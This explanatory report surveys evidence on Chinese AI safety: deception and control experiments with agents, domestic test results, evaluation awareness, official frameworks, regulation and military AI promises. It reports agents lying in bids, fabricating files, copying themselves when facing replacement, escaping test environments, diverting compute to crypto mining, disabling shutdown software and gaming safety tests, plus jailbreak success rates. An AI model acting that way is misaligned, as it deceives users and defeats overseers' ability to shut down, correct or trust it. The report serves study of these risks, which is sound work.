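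In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents compete for customer contracts. Each agent received a description of its product and the customer's needs, then made a bid. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88% with Kimi K2 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds. American models produced similar results.

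The 84–88% figures are high partly because a single false claim was enough for a session to count. If a session contained ten claims and each had a 20% chance of being false, 89% of sessions would include at least one false claim. The result still matters to buyers, because Chinese government guidance from May 2026 lists bidding as a task for AI agents.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents built on both Chinese and American models guessed at answers, substituted other sources or fabricated files instead of reporting that they couldn't finish. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

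Other studies looked for behaviour that could make an agent hard to control. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that a system running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, without being told to, copied itself to another computing environment after it came across information that it was about to be replaced. The researchers had set up the situation to test for this, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

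Some of the best evidence comes from developers' accounts of accidents. The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said the agent had connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek said in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and that it had tightened access controls. These accounts are more informative than general assurances or laboratory scenarios because the admissions are embarrassing and the developers hadn't staged the events.

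Colville surveyed Chinese developers' technical papers and found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. Reuters also found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. In the same month, Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such cases. His remark was consistent with the public record at the time, which may be incomplete because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public.

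Two months later, Ding and Anderson reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment. Unlike some American agents, it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The case weakens Xu's suggestion, and it became known through a test outside China.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. These findings are compatible with that, because a company can test regularly and still have agents that misbehave. In the experiments that included both Chinese and American agents, the two groups behaved much alike, which contradicts any impression that the Chinese ones are better controlled.

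### Testers inside China

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, has published some of the harshest results. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek). It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China gives the rates behind the ratings. People without expertise got the models to write working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When CAICT used more advanced jailbreaks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

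These results are more credible because CAICT belongs to a ministry with an interest in the success of Chinese AI. They also fit CAISI's finding that Chinese models will help build cyberattacks, at least when the request isn't openly malicious. Two testers that answer to rival governments are unlikely to share a bias that would produce the same result. But CAICT issues safety certificates, so it benefits from evidence of weak safeguards, which makes its assessments look more necessary.

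ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its results. For example, CAICT reported that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" tripled under attack. This shows that the industry has a problem, but it doesn't help a company choose between DeepSeek and Qwen. One of the few results that names a model came from a joint test with Ant Group, an affiliate of DeepSeek's competitor Alibaba. It found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

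Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, had concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed mostly to hallucination. He now says he was wrong because he had missed the coding assessments. CAICT's published record is therefore better than it looked, though hard for outsiders to find.

CAICT planned to issue certificates after its 2026 assessments, but companies choose whether to register, so a developer that expects to fail can stay away. A certificate might show that one model passed, but the share of models that passed would be weak evidence about the industry. CAICT didn't face this problem with the coding models because it could download them without anyone's permission.

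Concordia AI, which writes AI Safety in China, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that evaluates models from the outside. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August AI Safety in China reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia put these unwelcome findings in its own headlines. If the second version changed the tests as well as adding newer models, some of the rise could be due to the new tests.

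Concordia depends on good relations with developers and government bodies, though it is neither itself. It wrote its risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and holds a forum at the World AI Conference. China Media Project calls it "well-connected" and thinks it amplifies Beijing's promises on safety. A group in this position may find it easier to report that risks are rising across the industry than to criticise one powerful company.

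Fangcun AI did criticise one company, DeepSeek. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and named the model when it published the results. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

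Fangcun also found that the model did better than earlier versions of V4 in several tests, including some on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. This gives some support to DeepSeek's statement that it keeps updating its safeguards. The drop from 39% to 2% also means that safety depends heavily on the customer. DeepSeek advises customers to limit what agents can do and require human approval for important operations. A customer who ignores such advice could get much worse behaviour.

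Fangcun said it took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and it used the same public service as any customer. Testing ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version only on the 17th, so some runs were probably of older versions for comparison. Of the three Chinese testers, Fangcun has made its results the easiest for outsiders to check, because it named the model and anyone with an account can try to repeat the tests while DeepSeek keeps that model available.

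### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the testers run the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models from their weights, with no added filters, because that is how someone who downloads them would use them. It tested the American models through their developers' services, with the filters on. This fairly compares what users can get each model to do, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse less often than Anthropic trained Claude to, because Anthropic's filters may have blocked requests that Claude itself would have answered. An American open-weight model would be a better match for that comparison. CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek.

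Filters can also make a Chinese developer's service look safer than its published weights. CAISI warns that its results might differ if it used Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service. Fangcun's results apply to DeepSeek's service, so a bank that runs the same model on its own machines can't assume they apply there.

The way testers choose attacks can change the score even more. Suppose one of 30 jailbreaks always works on a model and the other 29 never do. A tester who picks the best attack, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, would report a success rate of 100%, while one who averages over all 30 would report about 3%. The first figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, who needs only one method that works, and the second to a casual user who tries one at random. This may partly explain the gap between DeepSeek's 94% compliance in one test and 87% resistance in another, though the tests also used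 different models and requests.

Language may matter too, though the evidence is thin. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-linked media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. With only ten claims, that difference could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard also didn't test dangerous requests, so its results don't show whether safeguards against weapons are weaker in Mandarin.

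NewsGuard's test also shows that testers disagree about what counts as harm. When asked whether Taiwan's president held a Chinese identity card, the models avoided the question and repeated Beijing's position that Taiwan has no president of its own. NewsGuard failed that answer, though a Chinese regulator would probably have passed it. CAICT observes that foreign tests concentrate on the most advanced risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A developer that says its model "passed safety testing" could therefore be telling the truth, but about different harms from the ones a foreign reader has in mind.

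### Models that recognise a test

All of these results apply outside the tests only if models behave the same way there. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Neo Research measured it with an Anthropic test that puts the model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. The Next Web reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest of any model Neo tested.

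Accounts differ on what these percentages mean. The Next Web describes them as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its response. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes evaluation awareness only as the ability to recognise a test. The difference matters because a model that recognises a test but behaves the same way does not distort the result.

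A made-up example shows how much test results could mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose Kimi K2.6 misbehaves in 10% of tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15%, so Kimi looks safer. Suppose also that each model recognises tests at the rate Neo reported and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. All of Kimi's misbehaviour then comes from the 40% of tests it doesn't recognise, where its rate is 25%. DeepSeek's comes from the 83% it doesn't recognise, where its rate is 18%. Kimi would therefore be the more dangerous of the two in real use. For a model that recognised 80% of tests, like Claude, a measured rate of 10% would mean a rate of 50% in real use.

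Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction might play along and do things it wouldn't do if it thought real people were at risk. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so the true rate at which the model resists shutdown could be higher or lower than 39%.

The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, according to The Next Web, so it isn't a sign of honesty. V4 Pro sometimes noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Chow reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months, as their general abilities improved. If that continues, safety tests of Chinese models will become less reliable as the models become more capable, which has already happened with American models.

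Clement Neo, who founded Neo Research, pointed out that developers' own tests have the same weakness. But developers also have records of what their models do for real customers, in situations that nobody staged. Outside testers can't see those records for Kimi, DeepSeek or Claude unless the developers share them.

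## What government statements on AI risk show

On 14 September 2026, China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for slower AI development by warning against "fearmongering". The same day, a committee under China's internet regulator published a document about AI models that refuse to shut down and break into other people's systems. No test can measure what a government believes, so anyone judging how worried Beijing is has to decide how much weight to give each text.

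### Reading one document closely

Analysts usually start by checking who issued a text, because Chinese documents vary in rank. Laws from the National People's Congress rank highest, followed by State Council regulations and then rules from ministries and regulators such as the CAC. All of these bind companies. Technical standards rank lower, and most are voluntary. A leader's speech isn't law, but officials and companies study it for signs of what the government will reward or punish.

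Analysts also consider who a statement was written for and in what language. A statement in English for foreign journalists is more likely to be meant mainly as publicity than instructions in Chinese for engineers. They then check whether the text is binding and whether funding, standards or enforcement followed.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) carries much less authority than a law, but more than the opinion of a few experts. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the framework to "the Chinese government", but its cover names only TC260, a standards committee. The committee explains in the preface that it drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

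At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The English wording comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. TC260's fifth principle lists the same four things in the same order and then, like Xi, turns to abuse and malicious use. The committee seems to have copied Xi's line, so the wording has his authority behind it but reveals little about what the committee's own experts think.

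The framework is 48 pages long in Chinese and more than 80 in English translation. It contains guidelines for people who develop, deploy, run and use AI systems, so most of its readers are probably Chinese, but TC260 evidently wanted foreigners to read it too. The day after the launch, the foreign ministry's spokesman cited it as evidence of Beijing's efforts, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

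The three versions of the framework show how official thinking has changed. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, describes the first two. In 2024 the drafters couldn't rule out that future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added a principle on preventing loss of control and a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence.

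In 2026 TC260 described behaviour that the industry had already reported. Some models had disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others had hidden their actions from evaluators, or broken out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 also noted signs that AI was starting to speed up its own improvement, and wrote that people should watch whether this would become too fast for humans to control. It named no companies. The best-known break-in of this kind involved OpenAI's agents, so the warning caused China little embarrassment.

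In a single sentence, TC260 calls AI innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risks the "starting point" of governance. Depending on which half they quote, people can use it to argue that China is reckless or that it is careful.

The framework isn't binding. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that the framework recommends that developers check safety during training but gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to watch. TC260 recommends grading risks partly by a system's "level of intelligence", but no legal duty begins when a model reaches a certain capability. If a company found that its newest model could break into a power grid, the framework alone would not oblige it to delay the launch or tell anyone.

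It is too early to know what will follow version 3.0, but TC260's earlier work did lead to further steps. The committee published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies in the same month as version 2.0. By spring 2026 it had set up a working group on AI safety and produced a 90-page report on agents, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Spending would be better evidence than more documents, but TC260 writes standards and doesn't fund laboratories, so readers would have to look for it in ministry budgets.

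### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from enemies. On the framework's cover, TC260 translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in its own name. Jeffrey Ding uses both words in ChinAI, which gives the title of a CAICT report as "AI Safety/Security Governance". The four authors' affiliations include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

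Chinese officials use the word for "safety", which also means "security", broadly. Under the Party's doctrine of "comprehensive national security", almost anything that might threaten the political system counts as a security matter. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, notes that the doctrine now includes "AI security". This explains some entries in TC260's framework that look odd to English speakers. The framework's list of AI's "inherent safety risks" includes attacks that make a model produce illegal information, a category that in China includes some political speech. It also includes foreign export controls, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

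Translating *anquan* as "security" or "safety" can change what a promise seems to mean. Both Xi's speech and the framework call for a firm *anquan dixian* (安全底线), literally an *anquan* "bottom line". MIRI quotes Xi as wanting to "strengthen the line of security", which suggests police, borders and the survival of the state. With "safety", the word TC260 uses throughout its English table of contents, the same phrase suggests a limit on how dangerous a model may become. An AI researcher would probably welcome the "safety" version and distrust the "security" one.

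Neither translation is wrong. In its first principle, TC260 follows the phrase with a list of what it wants to protect: the public's legal rights, the interests of society, national security, and human survival. A Chinese official can use the sentence to justify censoring a chatbot or stopping a dangerous experiment.

Other words besides *anquan* are difficult to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. TC260 also translates the Chinese term for one category of risk as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so someone reading only the English version could easily take them for two categories.

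### What officials tell different audiences

Xi's speech in Shanghai was the first time he is known to have spoken of losing control of AI specifically. At a meeting of Party leaders in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that safety used to come near the end of leaders' speeches or get a brief, dutiful mention, but that this time Xi gave it a prominent place.

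But Xi was speaking partly to influence audiences abroad. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan thinks his main target was developing countries, which might prefer Chinese AI and a Chinese-led organisation to American ones. Arcesati also doubts that "loss of control" meant quite what Western researchers mean by it. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay on human control that was largely about preserving people's judgement and power as AI spreads, rather than about operators losing control of a model.

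Officials and state media sounded much less concerned in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other American executives called for slower development. The Global Times called the idea a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then made the remark about fearmongering, but a day later he asked for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control".

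Guo's two statements are easier to reconcile if Beijing objected more to who would set the pace of AI development than to the worry about its risks. Amodei had also written that a key part of his plan was to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so Chinese officials didn't have to invent that motive. Even the Global Times editorial treated loss of control as a real risk, and argued that leaving China out would increase it. The September statements are therefore good evidence that Beijing opposes an American-led slowdown, but weak evidence that it thinks the danger is imaginary.

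The CAICT report is more useful on that question because the institute wrote it mainly for Chinese officials and companies. The November 2025 report recommends prioritizing risks by their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Leaks of personal data from chatbots get medium priority because they do limited damage but happen often. AI Safety in China reports that losing control of a highly advanced AI gets medium-to-low priority because, although it would be extremely severe, it seems unlikely soon. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and preparation.

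Anyone who had heard only Xi's speech would probably have expected a higher ranking. Timing may explain part of the difference, since CAICT published its report eight months before the speech and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. CAICT's parent, the industry ministry, also has factories and companies to promote, which may have influenced the ranking.

Officials in other jobs have different concerns about AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that month that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen also described AI as a weapon in a "cognitive war" against the Party, according to Samm Sacks's *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في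 الصين* (2026). His worry about what China's enemies might do with AI is little evidence that he fears losing control of Chinese models.

### What the rules require

Chinese regulators do impose binding rules on AI, but most of them concern services that the public uses.

| Measure | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Content, training data and user protection in public services |
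| Security standards for generative AI, in force from November 2025 | Recommended on paper, needed in practice for CAC filing | 31 risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values" |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Committees that review AI projects before they start |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Official policy with loosely worded duties | Agents, including "operational loss of control" |
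| Rules on AI companions, in force from 15 July 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence and protection of children |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| National standard on agent safety | Still a draft, but will bind companies | Agents |

Companies take the binding rules seriously. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. CNA treats this as evidence that Beijing will delay AI when regulation hasn't caught up. The delay shows that the government can hold back releases, but the rules were mostly about content and users, so it doesn't show that the government would hold back a model for fear of losing control of it.

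The rules on AI companions had a similar effect. Chinese technology companies told Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, that they were anxious about complying, and some withdrew their companion agents from app stores. The CAC and four other agencies had already softened the draft. For instance, companies no longer need to have a human take over when a user seems suicidal, although they must still step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Provisions on children became stricter, and companies may not offer minors a virtual partner.

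The May 2026 policy on agents comes closer to addressing the dangers in the framework. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They also want users to have the final say over decisions. But a duty to "improve" is hard to enforce, because a company can meet it with a slight improvement even if its safeguards remain poor.

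A mandatory standard could turn this into a test that a product passes or fails. Mandatory national standards in China have reference numbers starting with GB, while recommended ones start with GB/T. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard on agent safety would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value as evidence will depend on how specific its rules are. Developers would have to make real changes to meet a rule that an agent must stop when told to, if an outside laboratory tested this in a set number of trials, but not to meet a rule that a company must have "appropriate shutdown measures".

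Chinese law contains little else on advanced risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it creates no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023 and has shown no hurry since. In April 2026, state media published two articles arguing against such a law for now. The legal scholar Zhou Hui wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI projects, which suggests he doesn't think it clearly has that authority today.

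This could change quickly. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregator's summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes new standards and planned legislation that would cover AI from development onwards, but none of the reports gives a date. The United States doesn't have the stronger version in law either, since Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies is only a proposal.

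CnAISDA has no power to inspect a company or block a release. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that its international work had not yet produced substantive safety policy in China, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. Its influence comes mostly from its members, such as Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

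Even CnAISDA's role in representing China abroad may be shrinking. In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the world AI organisation that has since been founded in Shanghai would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for international work on safety. TC260 names the new organisation, but not CnAISDA, in the framework's principle on international cooperation.

### The dispute over sincerity

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think that concern in China about severe AI risks is real and growing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the second version of the framework as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers believe, and finds growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Tse agrees, and told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ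 in how they frame and rank them.

Their best evidence is that the warnings have become more specific and moved up the hierarchy. A small group of scientists began discussing these dangers in the late 2010s. The idea then reached a standards committee, and by 2026 it was in a speech by Xi. If officials only wanted to impress foreigners, they could have repeated one vague sentence every year, without needing to tell Chinese engineers how models deceive evaluators or start work on a binding standard.

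In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), Sheehan says safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that leaders "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers were seeing an "imagined convergence", and gave the domestic safety commitments of December 2024 as an example. Singer had found a "strong similarity" between these commitments and international thinking on catastrophic risk. But ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the security standards for generative AI, which list political content as the first risk. The standards require companies to have at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. A set of sample questions, sold as a supplement, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

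The group then tested three Chinese chatbots on one such topic, asking them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen named some but added official messages about national unity. In a later study, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese ones, and found official guidance in models from all ten.

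This is strong evidence of what Chinese companies have to do when they promise "safety", but much weaker evidence that Beijing doesn't care about losing control of AI. The Party would censor chatbots whether or not it feared losing control of AI, so the censorship is almost no evidence about that fear. Sheehan and Singer also acknowledge the censorship, writing of the Party's "unwavering focus" on the content of information. China Media Project's article also came before the last two versions of the framework and Xi's speech.

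The sceptics have a better argument about priorities. The CAC enforces the rules on political content every day, before and after a chatbot's launch, whereas the warnings about loss of control are still mostly advice. Sheehan and his colleagues can reply that new concerns take time to become rules, and that the agent standard is coming. Once published, the standard will show how much inconvenience the government is willing to impose on its own companies, so both sides will find it harder to keep their positions.

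Some sceptics also point to how Chinese officials have behaved in meetings. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst said that Beijing had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. This counts against Beijing's sincerity in those talks, but it may show only that the foreign ministry ran them, and we can't infer from it what the engineers at TC260 think.

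Lu suggests another explanation for the change. When Chinese models were far behind, their dangers seemed remote and regulating applications seemed enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China's leaders have more to fear from them and more to gain by appearing responsible to foreign customers and governments. Either motive would produce the same speeches. Xi repeated in Washington in September that AI must stay under human control, but Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

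The analysts have their own interests. Concordia AI joined TC260's working group on AI safety in 2026, so when Tse praises a planned Chinese standard, he is speaking about a system his organisation takes part in. Carnegie's researchers rely on interviews with Chinese experts, who may be less willing to talk to a harsh critic. On the other side, a Swedish agency for countering foreign influence operations paid for *Guided Intelligence*. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the main documents are public, so others can check each side's reading of them.

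The evidence supports Sheehan's cautious version better than the claim that Beijing shares Western fears or that it is pretending. Chinese experts and standards officials seem worried, and they have got their concerns into important documents. The government also plainly puts economic growth and political control first. If regulators delayed a leading Chinese model because it had resisted shutdown in a test, that would be much stronger evidence of concern among top leaders than any speech so far.

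### Targets mistaken for achievements

Readers can also overestimate China's strength by treating a government plan as a description of the present. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% for the use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Quoting that figure without the date makes it look like current use. Local officials also have reason to report progress towards the target, much as provincial leaders did with GDP.

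Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that mistakes like this distort American debates. She thinks many people in Washington believe China is about to win at AI, even though its models consistently trail in tests. She attributes this belief to mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and a few examples for the whole picture, and explains each error in her analysis of talent, electricity and data.

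On talent, Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. The evidence usually given is a handful of famous people who returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level, and the chip shortage gives researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

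The study can't settle the question, because it covers only people who had already moved to the United States. Many of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China and never left. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. She presents this as a weakness, but a company that gets within months of the frontier with so few people may be using them very well.

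China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often treat as a decisive advantage. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that China has less electricity per person (roughly half as much, since it has about four times as many people). The figure per person isn't very relevant, though, because a data centre needs spare power in one place, however much the average household uses. Her stronger point is that electricity is useless for AI without chips to run on it. Cheap power lets Chinese companies make do with less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced ones they lack.

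The Chinese government calls data a strategic national asset, but that policy doesn't show that Chinese AI developers have a data advantage. Models first learn from text that is mostly on the open internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese, so China's surveillance systems may help developers less than people assume. Much of the country's other online activity takes place inside apps such as WeChat, which outside developers can't search and whose owners have little reason to share their data.

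Raw text also matters less than it did. Developers now put more of their computing power into post-training, the later stage in which a model practises particular skills. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Camera footage and chat records are of little use for post-training, which requires specially made material, such as difficult programming tasks with reliable ways to check the answers. Qian finds that China's industry for producing such material is at a very early stage compared with America's, despite government encouragement.

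Qian wants Washington to stop using fear of China as a reason not to regulate AI, so she has an incentive to emphasise China's weaknesses. Her figures on talent and data are still better evidence than a government plan, because they describe what people and companies have done.

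## Military promises and how they could be checked

China has made several promises about military AI, but they rule out little that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are likely to want, and none gives outsiders a way to check compliance. Foreign analysts learn most from the PLA's procurement notices.

### What Beijing has promised

The nuclear understanding is the clearest of these promises. After Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country would break this promise if it built a system that could order a nuclear strike by itself. The promise would still allow a country to use AI to look for incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a leader who has only minutes to decide.

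The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the deal more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control normally includes warning systems, communications and planning, so such a deal would be a much bigger concession than either government announced. The promise in Lima required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. Even so, it was a change from the talks in Geneva six months earlier. According to people who attended, the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

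China's position on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human help, depends on an unusually narrow definition. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, Chinese diplomats listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes while it carries out its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. That April, the Chinese delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

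China's proposed ban would not cover a drone that finds and kills people by itself but has a working off switch. In 2022 China proposed treating highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. Few commanders want a weapon they can't stop, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would forbid almost nothing useful to an army.

The US defence department uses a broader definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. But the department doesn't ban these weapons. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American officials decide what is appropriate. China and the US could build the same drone and each say it had followed its own policy.

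China has become less willing to sign international declarations on military AI. In February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a "call to action" at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. It attended the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but did not endorse the more detailed blueprint. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. None of these documents is legally binding. In endorsing the 2023 call, China supported the responsible use of military AI but did not agree to give up any specific weapon or practice.

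The State Council's arms control white paper of November 2025 is similarly general. It urges countries to develop and use military AI prudently, opposes using it to seek absolute military superiority, and calls for human control of weapon systems. Any government can call its rival's programme a bid for superiority and its own defensive. "Human control" would rule out a weapon that nobody can stop, but it covers an operator who approves every shot and, arguably, an officer who launches 200 drones and can recall them.

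The latest promise is known only from an American official's account. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would forbid a drone from choosing its own target. The second is that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which would let a drone choose its target as long as a person had ordered the operation.

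No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention weapons or the military. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but it is hard to hold Xi to a statement his government hasn't published.

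### What the PLA's purchases show

Procurement notices are often better evidence than speeches because officials write them for suppliers, who need to know what the PLA wants. CSET, the research centre that studied costly signals, has examined these notices in several reports.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report, examined more than 66,000 procurement records that the PLA posted over about eight months of 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, and other contracts covered intelligence analysis, electronic warfare and software that predicts when equipment will break down. The report estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

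A second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won more than one, about three-quarters were private companies or other suppliers without declared ties to the state. This undermines any general assurance that China's private technology industry stays out of military work, though it doesn't show that a particular company, such as Moonshot, takes part.

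CSET could read only what the PLA chose to publish. Secret contracts don't appear, which makes researchers' totals too low, and many public notices omit the price or the technical details. The PLA is least likely to advertise its work on nuclear forces and offensive hacking, so the public record has the least information on the areas where China's promises matter most. Chinese officials also use the word "intelligent" for anything from a combat drone to a warehouse system. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as AI, and a broad definition can make their totals too high.

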